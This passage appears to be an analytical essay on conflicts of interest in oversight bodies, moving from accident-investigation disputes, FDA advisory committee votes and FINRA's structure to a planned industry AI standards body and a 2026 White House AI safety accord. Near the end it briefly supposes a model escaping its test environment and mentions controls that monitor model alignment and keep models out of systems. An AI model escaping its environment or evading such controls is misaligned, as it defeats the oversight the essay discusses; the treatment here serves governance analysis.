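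The NTSB thought the shorter intervals were still too long, because most crashes develop in a few seconds. European rules already required a visual warning within 15 seconds, and Tesla said its cars in Europe complied, so it could hardly claim that faster warnings were impractical at low speeds in America.

Tesla paid more attention to NHTSA, which can force a recall. In October 2021, while the NTSB was still waiting for an answer from Tesla, the company replied to a NHTSA investigation of Autopilot and asked the regulator to keep the information confidential. In December 2023, it recalled about two million cars in the US to add more warnings and checks, after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla said it disagreed with that analysis but issued the recall anyway, presumably because NHTSA could have compelled it.

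Tesla's silence is fairly strong evidence that the company would not accept supervision from a body without legal powers, but weaker evidence that Autopilot was unsafe. The case that Autopilot was unsafe rests on the crashes, the car's data and Tesla's untested assumption about drivers, and it would be about as strong if Tesla had replied in 2017.

### How states comment on each other's reports

Governments can be reviewed parties too, and air accidents often lead to disputes between them. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. If the crash is in international waters, the country that registered the aircraft leads it. Either can delegate the investigation to another country. The countries of the airline, the designer and the manufacturer can each send a representative, who may bring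 advisers from companies such as Boeing.

The lead investigator must send its draft report to these states and normally gives them 60 days to comment. It can then change the report to reflect a comment. If it doesn't, the state that made the comment can have it appended to the published report, as long as the comment concerns a specific technical point on which the two couldn't agree. No state can veto the report, unlike the loser of a GATT case, and nobody has to sign a compromise.

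The procedure makes it easy for a state to refuse to concur. A government will often object when its airline or manufacturer is at fault, and also when it has found a real error. An objection is therefore almost as likely when the findings are right as when they are wrong, and most of the useful information is in its content.

### EgyptAir 990

On 31 October 1999 an EgyptAir Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. The plane crashed in international waters, so Egypt had the right to investigate, but it delegated the task to the United States. In March 2002 the NTSB attributed the crash to the control inputs of the relief first officer, a co-pilot who was alone in the cockpit when the dive began. It did not determine why he made them.

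Egypt rejected this and blamed a mechanical failure in the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. It had strong reasons to do so whether or not the finding was correct. The government owned the airline and supervised its pilots, and the idea that an Egyptian pilot had deliberately killed his passengers caused great offence in Egypt. The United States had an opposing interest, because a fault in the 767 would have harmed Boeing. But the NTSB had shown that it would blame an American aircraft when, in 1999, it attributed the 1994 crash of a USAir Boeing 737 to its rudder system.

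Egypt based its objection on damage in the mechanism of the right elevator, arguing that a double failure there could have forced the nose down. The NTSB examined failures of this kind with Boeing's help and found that none would have produced the movements on the flight recorder. It also found that the crew could have recovered from such failures.

The recorders held other evidence that an elevator failure doesn't explain. Somebody disconnected the autopilot and reduced the engines to idle before the dive. The co-pilot calmly repeated an Arabic phrase meaning "I rely on God" and did not call for help. After the captain hurried back and asked what was happening, the two elevators moved in opposite directions, as they would if one pilot pulled and the other pushed. Somebody also cut the fuel to the engines. A pilot fighting a mechanical fault might do one of these things, but it is hard to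 see why he would do them all.

Egypt's refusal therefore adds almost nothing to the case against the co-pilot, since Egypt would also have refused if he had been innocent. Its reasons deserved to be tested, and they failed. Egypt had a stronger objection to talk of suicide, because the NTSB made a finding about what the co-pilot did, not about his motive.

Egypt's later record doesn't help its credibility. After a Flash Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Sharm el-Sheikh in 2004, American and French investigators concluded that the captain had become disoriented. Egypt, which led the investigation, said the evidence did not establish a probable cause. Two cases are limited evidence, but Egypt declined to blame an Egyptian pilot in both.

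### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the crash to software called MCAS, which had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. The United States took part in the investigation because Boeing made the aircraft, and France because a French company helped make the engines.

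This time the investigator also had a conflict of interest, since the Ethiopian government owns the airline. A report that focused on Boeing's software and said little about the crew suited Ethiopia. The Americans had an obvious reason to want more about the crew, so neither side's preference is evidence about what happened in the cockpit.

The NTSB agreed with Ethiopia about MCAS but objected to what the report left out. It argued that the pilots had not used the electric trim switches enough, which could counteract MCAS, and had left the engines at high thrust, so the aircraft flew too fast to control easily by hand. It also wanted the report to examine how well the airline had prepared its crews, especially after MCAS caused a Lion Air 737 MAX to crash less than five months earlier.

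The American comments on the Ethiopian crash deserve more weight than Egypt's on EgyptAir 990 because the Americans conceded the point that hurt Boeing most. Their comments are also narrower. Even if all of them are right, MCAS is still the main cause of the crash, and the report only needs more detail about the crew. Egypt's claim about the elevators, if correct, would have disproved the NTSB's explanation.

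France's investigators made similar criticisms of how the report treated the crew's actions, which is some evidence that the criticisms were fair. Airbus, Boeing's main rival, has its headquarters in France, so a French official with a national bias would probably have preferred a report that blamed only Boeing. But the French and American investigators had worked on the same inquiry and seen the same recordings, so their views were not fully independent.

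The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. Ethiopia blamed an electrical fault that it traced to the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB thought that something, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor's external vane just after take-off. In its view, the sudden jump in the recorded angle and the fault in the vane's heater a few seconds later fitted a broken vane better than bad wiring. The American explanation seems more likely, because it accounts for both signals with one event. It is also the more favourable one for Boeing, and nobody found the remains of a bird. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on one sensor, so the cause of the failure makes little difference to the company's responsibility for the software.

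Ethiopia handled these objections badly. The NTSB said that the electrical finding was not in the draft it had reviewed, so it had no chance to comment before publication. It also said that Ethiopia had linked to an older version of the NTSB's comments instead of appending the latest one. The NTSB then published the comments itself. An investigator confident of its evidence loses little by printing an objection next to it, so the omission makes Ethiopia's electrical theory somewhat less believable. The omission doesn't weaken the finding about MCAS, which the Americans had accepted.

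## How members with financial ties vote on US drug advisory committees

The NTSB keeps manufacturers out of its votes, so its record can't show how members with a financial stake would vote. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets some members with a stake vote. It has about 30 advisory committees of outside experts, many of which vote on whether it should approve a drug. The meetings are public, so researchers have been able to compare thousands of votes with the interests members declared.

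### Who may speak and who may vote

The sponsor, the company that makes the drug under review, has no seat on the committee. It presents its case, then the committee discusses the drug and votes. The FDA makes the final decision.

According to the Government Accountability Office's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), members fill in a confidential form before each meeting about investments, consulting work, grants and other interests linked to the topic, including those of their spouses and dependent children. The FDA relies on what members report and doesn't check other sources.

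Federal law generally bars committee members from meetings that could affect their own finances. When the FDA finds a conflict, it can exclude the member or grant a waiver. To grant a waiver, it must decide that the interest is too small to affect the member's work, or that the committee's need for the member outweighs the conflict. It must publish the size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. In January 2025, for example, it let a member with shares worth $25,000 to $50,000 in two competing firms take part.

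Members can also have a relationship that makes them look partial but doesn't break the law on financial interests. The FDA can authorise these members to take part too, but it doesn't publish these decisions.

Exclusions are uncommon. From June 2018 to September 2024, 17 of the FDA's drug committees sent members 2,566 invitations, which led to 123 recusals (4.8%) and 51 waivers (2%). The cancer drugs committee accounted for 57 of the recusals and 24 of the waivers. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the FDA excluded the right members, because it withdrew its ten-step guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026. A 2012 law requires the agency to publish such guidance.

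Drug committees also have an industry representative, who joins the discussion but doesn't vote and is exempt from the conflict rules. According to BioPharma Dive, this person is supposed to speak for the industry as a whole, not for an employer. By law, the matters before the committee must not directly affect the representative, so that person shouldn't come from the company under review.

### The 2025 limit on company employees

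In April 2025 the FDA said that, "where statutorily allowed", it would stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official committee members. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, called their membership a "cozy relationship". The employees can still attend meetings and present their views.

The FDA's new policy of limiting industry representatives on its advisory committees may change little. The law requires an industry representative on drug committees, and the researcher Genevieve Kanter guessed in BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'* that the FDA could remove them only from committees older than a 1997 statute. The policy also allows rare exceptions for expertise that only a company employee has. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a research centre critical of the committees, thought the new policy sounded much like the existing one, according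 to Inside Health Policy's *In Vague Announcement, FDA Says It Will Cut Ad Comm Conflicts*.

The restriction targets people who had no vote, but some voting members have less obvious ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, found that 38% of meetings included a patient or consumer representative active in a group that drug companies helped fund. At 11% of meetings, the sponsor was one of the funders. The study covered nearly 240 meetings between 2013 and 2022, according to HealthDay's *FDA Patient, Consumer Reps Often Tied To Pharma-Funded Groups* (2026). The study doesn't show that these ties changed any votes.

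The FDA has also used the committees much less. In Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025), a researcher says the current administration has cancelled nearly all their meetings and convened ad hoc panels instead, some with apparent intellectual conflicts of interest. GAO counted five such panels in 2025, and FDA officials say the law on advisory committees doesn't cover them. An agency can therefore tighten the rules for its committees and still take advice from elsewhere.

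The FDA may be about to use the committees more. Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026) reports that the agency began a national drive on 30 September 2026 to recruit voting members and consumer representatives. The first nomination deadlines were in November.

### Common conflicts and unchanged majorities

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) is based on the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict. At 22%, more than half of the committee's regular members had one.

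Members were recused in only 22 cases, or 1% of their appearances, and the transcripts gave a reason for four. One member had to withdraw because he had invented a competing product. After disclosing the conflict, he presented in the public session of the same meeting. GAO's later recusal rate is higher, but it includes people who dropped out before the meeting, so the FDA hasn't necessarily become stricter.

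Lurie and colleagues could compare votes for and against a specific drug at 76 meetings. Removing everyone with a declared conflict would not have changed the majority at any of them, but it would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight.

Arithmetic, rather than bias, may explain much of the difference between those last two numbers, because the study measured the margin in votes. If a committee backs a drug by 12 to 0 and three members have conflicts, removing them leaves 9 to 0, which counts as less favourable even though nobody disagreed.

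A better test is to compare members at the same meeting when the vote was split. Members with any conflict were about 10% more likely than their colleagues to favour the drug, with a margin of error from 3% to 17%. Oddly, the effect was clearest for members with ties to the sponsor's competitors, who were 20% more likely to favour it. Only 11 meetings allowed this comparison for ties to the sponsor itself, too few to tell whether those ties made members more or less favourable.

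Peter Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wanted stricter rules, when he found that excluding members with financial ties would not have changed any majority. The finding is more believable because it did not help his group's cause. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that the FDA's supporters took it as proof that the rules were working. Lurie replied that nobody would accept a biased juror just because the verdict would have been the same.

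The votes of members with conflicts can decide a committee's recommendation, as they did at a 2005 meeting on three painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the votes of the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting fell outside the study's period, and would have been excluded anyway because the FDA had classified it as a general discussion.

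### Members tied only to the sponsor

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. (Pham-Kanter and Genevieve Kanter are the same person.) The paper separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to the sponsor's competitors.

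Members tied only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members who had no ties. For members tied to both sides, the odds were 1.16 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance. For those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were nearly five times as high. The Incidental Economist's *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) converts these results to probabilities. Committee members overall voted for the sponsor 52% of the time, compared with 63% for those tied only to the sponsor and 84% for those on an advisory board for the sponsor alone.

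The 84% figure is the most striking and probably the least precise. Only about 13% of participants had any financial interest, and about one in seven of those interests was a seat on an advisory board or steering committee. Some of the members with those seats also worked with competitors, so the estimate can be based on only a small fraction of the votes.

Both studies could be right about ties to the sponsor. A rise from 52% to 63% makes a favourable vote about 1.2 times as likely, and the 11 meetings in the earlier study were too few to rule out an increase of that size. Their findings on ties to competitors are harder to reconcile, since Pham-Kanter found no detectable bias among members with those ties.

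Other studies have found weaker effects or none. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. A broader definition reversed the link, and members' expertise explained their votes better than conflicts under either definition. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) found no association on the committee for gastrointestinal drugs. Members with ties only to the sponsor are probably somewhat more likely to vote for approval, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

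### When a tilt changes the majority

Suppose a committee votes 8 to 5 in favor of a drug, and two of the eight have financial ties to the sponsor. Without them the vote is 6 to 5, still in favor. If the vote had been 7 to 6, removing them would make it 5 to 6, against the drug. When all the conflicted members are on the winning side, removing them reverses the result only if they outnumber the winning margin.

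This test doesn't account for how those two members would have voted without their ties. If they would have supported the drug anyway, it exaggerates the effect of the money. It also can't detect whether they persuaded colleagues during the discussion. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* notes that members of FDA committees voted one at a time until 2007, so those in Lurie's sample could hear some of their colleagues' votes before casting their own.

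This table shows how much the tilt changes the chance of a majority yes vote. Members without ties each vote yes 52% of the time, independently, and a simple majority decides. The last row shows an AI board on which the developer's two members always vote for release.

| Committee (invented) | How often the two tied members vote yes | Chance of a yes majority if they voted like the others | Actual chance |
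|---|---|---|---|
| 13 voters, two tied only to the sponsor | 63% | 56% | 61% |
| 13 voters, two on the sponsor's advisory board | 84% | 56% | 70% |
| 7 voters, two from the developer | 100% | 54% | 84% |

In the first row, the tilt changes the result at about one meeting in 20. The true figure is probably lower, because real committees are less evenly split than the row assumes, and 34 of the 76 votes in Lurie's sample were unanimous. A study of 76 meetings could easily miss an effect this small. A tilt is much more likely to change the result on the AI board, which is smaller and whose members with financial ties are employees of the company.

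### Bias or selection

None of these studies shows that money changed anyone's mind. A company looking for advisers will naturally approach doctors who already think well of its drug, and those doctors would vote for it more often even if the company had never paid them. The advisory board result is especially open to this explanation.

Lurie and colleagues suggest that having a conflict might simply indicate a favourable attitude to industry. Pham-Kanter's results count slightly against that, because if it were true, members with ties to several companies should also have leaned towards the sponsor. But her results don't rule out enthusiasm for one company's drug as an explanation, and the gap between her two ratios, 1.49 and 1.16, could be partly due to chance.

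Members with financial ties may also know more. The abstract of *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) notes that companies may work with the best experts, and describes a model that tries to separate a member's skill from their bias. If experts with ties are better at recognising a good drug, some of their extra yes votes are correct.

The FDA excludes members whose conflicts it considers too serious, so the studies cover only people it allowed to vote and can't show how the excluded members would have voted.

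Researchers could separate these explanations by following the same members before and after they began working for a company. Randomly assigning consulting contracts would be better still, but no regulator is likely to do that. Ending the payments should help if they cause the bias, but if companies pick people who already agree with them, a member who gives up the fees will probably go on voting the same way.

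### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure is the FDA's main alternative to exclusion, and it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) ran an experiment in which advisers helped other people guess the value of jars of coins. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. People did not discount the biased advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict, and the advisers exaggerated more after disclosing it. They seemed to feel that the warning made it morally acceptable to exaggerate, and they had a reason to compensate for the discount they expected.

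In an invented example, a client relies on an adviser with a conflict of interest to value a jar worth $20. If the adviser doesn't mention the conflict and says $24, the client believes it. An adviser who discloses the conflict says $28, and the client subtracts $3 and guesses $25. Disclosure has made the client more suspicious, but the client's estimate is now $5 too high instead of $4.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found more evidence for both mechanisms. Other laboratory results are mixed. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) acknowledges that feedback, penalties and social norms reduced the harm in some experiments, but argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. Cain has defended this view since 2005, so he has some interest in explaining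 away the exceptions. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) used coin jars again, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect, and still warns that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse.

The other members of an FDA committee are experts who can read the trial data themselves. They depend less on a conflicted colleague's advice than participants in these experiments did when guessing at a jar of coins. Members of an AI board who need the developer's staff to explain a test result are closer to those participants. Whatever effect disclosure has on the advice, it lets outsiders study the votes, and none of the voting studies would have been possible without it.

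### When the FDA overrules its committees

The FDA usually follows its committees' advice. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared the votes at 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 with the FDA's later actions. The agency departed from the committee's advice in 22% of cases, and in three quarters of those it was stricter than the committee.

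When the FDA disagreed with committees about safety measures such as new warnings or withdrawals, by contrast, it was usually more lenient. In RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, Zhang says that the FDA departed from the advice after 13 of 27 such meetings, and that 12 of the 13 counted as more lenient because it had not taken the recommended step within a year. Those 12 make up more than half of the roughly 21 cases in which the FDA was more lenient. In disagreements over both new products and safety measures, the FDA tended to leave things as they were, keeping new products off the market and existing ones on it.

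Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reached a different conclusion about the direction of disagreements between the FDA and its advisers. They looked only at prescription drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and found that the FDA's actions matched 88% of votes. When the two disagreed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval. The studies cover different products and years, which may explain the difference. They may also have treated late approvals differently. If a committee rejects a drug and the FDA approves it three years later on new evidence, it isn't clear that this counts as overruling the committee.

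The FDA doesn't sell the drugs it reviews, although it has a reputation to protect and faces political pressure. It still rejects expert advice in between one case in eight and one in five, so an AI company that occasionally overrules its safety board isn't necessarily acting in bad faith. It would look worse if the company overruled its board far more often than the FDA does, or always in favour of release. Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA departed from its committees more often when they were divided, so overruling a unanimous board needs more explanation than overruling a split one.

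The FDA was no more likely to depart from a committee's advice when some of its members had conflicts of interest. The agency may not have discounted those members' votes, or it may have had no need to, because they rarely decided the outcome.

### What a small AI board can borrow

An AI board could adopt the FDA's waiver rule almost unchanged. Before each meeting, it would have to publish which members have a conflict, how large the interest is, and why the board needs those members anyway. The rule works as well for a board of seven members as for 30 committees.

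The non-voting industry seat is harder to copy for AI. Dozens of drug companies can supply a representative whose employer has no stake in the drug under review. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a representative of "the industry" would usually work for the developer or one of its main rivals. It may be better to treat the developer as the FDA treats sponsors, and have it present its evidence and answer questions but leave before the board deliberates.

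Outside researchers will struggle to measure bias on a developer's safety board the way Pham-Kanter did. Suppose a board's two developer members vote for release 63% of the time and its five outside members 52%. Even if every vote is independent, a researcher would need about 110 decisions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would take 11 years on a board that makes ten decisions a year, and most of its members would have changed by then. A gap of 84% to 52% could show up after about ten decisions. Unanimous decisions would add nothing to the comparison, and researchers can't study votes that stay secret.

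A count of votes also can't show which members were right. With medicines, a market withdrawal or later trials sometimes settle the question. But an AI company may replace a model within months, before its faults become clear, and nobody learns how a blocked model would have behaved in use. A release without a disaster is weak evidence that the members who approved it judged the risk correctly.

The board could make up for some of this by having each member write down a provisional vote, with reasons, before and after the developer's presentation. If members repeatedly shift towards release after the presentation, the developer may have persuaded them with good evidence or with a slanted account. The written reasons would help a later reviewer tell which, even after a handful of decisions.

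## FINRA and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write safety standards for all developers of the most advanced AI models, and have tentatively named their project the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms, charges them fees and gives them seats on its board.

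### A plan without a government partner

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body in July 2026. He wanted it to test the most powerful AI systems before release and thought its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing the idea when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work on the standards body three days later.

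The companies originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House told the companies to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead alone and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. SAFA appears to have still been a plan in early December.

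Most of the known details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* relays their account, in which SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also define what AI companies' voluntary safety commitments require in practice, which could make breaches easier to identify.

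The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members think the government's testing centre, CAISI, lacks the resources to do enough testing. If SAFA does its own tests, it will issue findings about its founders' products, which the founders will sometimes dispute. If it only certifies auditors, most disputes will be between an auditor and a developer, and SAFA could hear appeals.

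Two people under discussion as scientific advisers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, already raise questions of recusal. Barnes would be advising on auditors' qualifications, and METR, which she runs, might want to qualify as an auditor. Christiano sits on OpenAI's safety committee, so he would presumably have to withdraw from any matter about OpenAI, as he does in his government job. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

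It is also unclear how SAFA would enforce its rules. FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. A firm that FINRA expels has to close or find another line of business, but a developer that SAFA expelled could go on selling its models. SAFA could write fines into its membership contracts, but a company that expected a large fine might resign first. Expulsion would hurt more if big customers or insurers refused to deal with developers that SAFA hadn't certified.

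### Meta's opposition and the critics' case

Constantin (2026) writes in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly telephoned Trump about a proposed AI regulator. Gold (2026) says in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg advised the president against the idea. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, also publicly opposed new rules, and 李 reports that their opposition stalled the government's version of the plan.

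Zuckerberg argued in September that competition and the threat of lawsuits already give each developer enough reason to be careful. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that his main example was Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent to improve security. He also said Meta already used independent evaluators and that other companies could "just do this too".

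Lawsuits do cost companies money. A few weeks earlier Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. But the states alleged harm that had already happened, and a safety body is supposed to prevent it. Liability also works poorly when the damage would exceed what the company could pay.

Meta's opposition is weak evidence about whether SAFA's standards would be sound. Three of Meta's competitors would be writing them, so Meta had a reason to object to good standards as well as bad ones. According to 李, SAFA would probably not assess Meta's models at first, but it would set the capability threshold that could bring them in later. A low threshold would burden a smaller rival, while a high enough one could exempt a competitor's dangerous model.

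Other critics also worry about who writes the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA's standards would shut out developers of open models, which anyone can download. Gomez competes with the three founders, but his objection is specific, and they could answer it by giving smaller developers seats.

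Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and has no competing product to sell, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that he also thought the request could look like "moat digging", or building a barrier against competitors.

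The companies may need Ferguson's agreement. AFP's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026) lists him among four leaders of a new federal AI task force. Its head, Jay Clayton, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees FINRA. He knows the FINRA model well, including how much it depends on the government.

According to 李, someone who worked with an earlier industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, made the more general criticism that companies and politicians sometimes create a new body mainly to show that they are responding to public concern. SAFA could answer that criticism by publishing a finding that led one of its founders to cancel a launch.

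### Who judges a case at FINRA

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in July that the success of a FINRA-style regulator for AI would depend on its design. FINRA's own design gives the industry more power at some stages than at others.

FINRA's by-laws require its public governors to outnumber those from the industry, and a public governor can't have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm. Member firms elect seven industry governors, with separate seats for small, mid-sized and large firms, so the largest firms can't take them all. The SEC must also approve most of FINRA's rules. The public governors and the SEC therefore each have a chance to stop a rule that merely protects existing firms.

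The balance is different when FINRA accuses a particular firm. A hearing panel consists of a hearing officer, who is a lawyer employed by FINRA, and two panelists who work or used to work in the industry. They decide by majority, so the two industry panelists can outvote the hearing officer. A firm that loses can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. FINRA's governors can also choose to review the council's decision.

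| Stage | Who decides | The industry's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing panel | A hearing officer and two panelists | Two of three |
| National Adjudicatory Council | 15 members | Slightly less than half |
| SEC | Government commissioners | None |
| Federal appeals court | Judges | None |

Industry panelists know how brokers work, so they may be harder to fool than a lawyer would be. They may also be lenient towards conduct that is common at their own firms. The later stages limit the harm from this, but FINRA's enforcement staff have to appeal a decision that is too lenient.

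A panelist must withdraw if they have a conflict of interest or a bias, or if someone could reasonably question their fairness for another reason. The accused firm or FINRA's enforcement staff can also request a panelist's removal by submitting a sworn statement of the facts within 15 days of learning of the problem. FINRA's chief hearing officer can appoint a replacement, which avoids the problem recusal created on the seven-member AI board, where an absence could count as a vote against the motion.

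FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can usually find panelists who don't compete directly with the accused. SAFA couldn't if it used its founders' current employees. If it accused OpenAI, industry panelists from the other two founders would work for rivals and have two of the three votes. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so in a case against Anthropic it would be both a rival and an investor. Musk has suggested that competing developers test one another's models, which would create the same conflict. Retired engineers and academics would be safer panelists, though many will own shares in one of these companies or hope to work for one.

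SAFA would also have no equivalent of the SEC, whose review protects the accused firm as well as the public. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body could not have so much power without government supervision. SAFA may avoid that legal problem by being voluntary, but its members would still need somewhere to appeal. Arbitrators from outside the industry could hear appeals if the membership contract provided for it.

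### Settling without admitting or denying

Most FINRA cases settle before any hearing. The firm signs a letter accepting a penalty and consenting to FINRA's findings "without admitting or denying" them. It gives up its right to a hearing and an appeal, and FINRA publishes the letter.

The formula draws heavily on a 1972 SEC policy. The SEC didn't want a defendant to accept a penalty and then tell the public it had done nothing wrong, so it refused to settle with defendants who denied the allegations. It treated a refusal to admit the allegations as a denial unless the defendant said it neither admitted nor denied them. FINRA's standard letter has traditionally also barred the firm from publicly denying the findings later, although the firm can still contest them in a lawsuit that doesn't involve FINRA.

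When nearly every firm that settles uses the formula, its use is almost no evidence of whether a firm was at fault. If 800 of 1,000 settling firms were at fault and 980 used it, between 80% and 82% of those 980 must have been at fault, compared with 80% of all settling firms. A firm's silence afterwards is no more informative, because the firm has promised not to deny the findings.

Settling is also weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it looks. If a hearing would cost $400,000 in legal fees and FINRA offers to settle for $100,000, a firm that is certain to win still saves $300,000 by settling. Whether a firm is innocent should affect its decision to settle more when the penalty would ruin the business. Meta settled with the states without admitting wrongdoing, and few companies would pay $18 billion merely to avoid legal fees. But the sum could also reflect a small chance of losing far more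 at trial.

Supporters of these settlements argue that a regulator with limited staff can close many more cases this way, and that injured customers get their money sooner. An admission could help other people sue the firm, so firms would fight more cases if they had to admit fault to settle. Those cases would take years, and the regulator would lose some of them.

Judge Jed Rakoff made the best-known objection in 2011, when he refused to approve a $285 million settlement between the SEC and Citigroup. He said that without an admission or a trial, he had no established facts to judge whether the deal was fair. An appeals court overturned his decision in 2014, holding that he had demanded too much. The court was probably right about a judge's job, but Rakoff's point still applies to the public, who may want to know whether the bank misled its customers.

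Other critics object to the ban on denials. A firm that settled to save money can't later say so, even if the finding was wrong, and outsiders can't learn from its reasons. In January 2024, the SEC rejected a petition to drop its ban. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in August 2025 but left room for challenges to how the SEC applied the ban in particular cases. The SEC had begun to demand admissions in some serious cases in 2013, though most defendants still settled without one.

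A safety body needs the facts more than a regulator does when the regulator's main aims are punishment and compensation. If a model escaped its test environment, other developers need to know how. SAFA could let a company settle without admitting fault but still require it to confirm or dispute each fact in the account of the incident. FINRA lets firms attach a statement of the steps they have taken to prevent a repeat. A similar statement from an AI company could be more useful to other developers than an admission, because someone can check whether the company took those steps.

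### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Under the agreement, which is not legally binding, each company is to adopt internal controls and hire an external auditor who reports to an independent committee of its board. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) carries a Semafor report that the companies and the government's task force agreed on the first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December.

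Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates from the White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and keep them out of systems they shouldn't enter |
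| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies will therefore hire auditors up to a month before they have the standards to audit against. An auditor who arrives early could help write better standards, but might also be reluctant to criticise them later. The commitment to a committee review has the weakest wording. The companies "agreed" to hire an auditor but only "will aim" to have the committee meet, and any disagreement between the auditor and management should come up at that meeting.

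None of these deadlines is for publishing what an auditor finds. If an auditor says a company's controls are inadequate and the committee sides with management, outsiders may never hear about it. The committee's members are also directors of the company, so they have much the same conflict as the company directors on OpenAI's safety committee. The company also chooses its auditor, who will probably want to keep the contract. Embedded evaluators face similar pressure.

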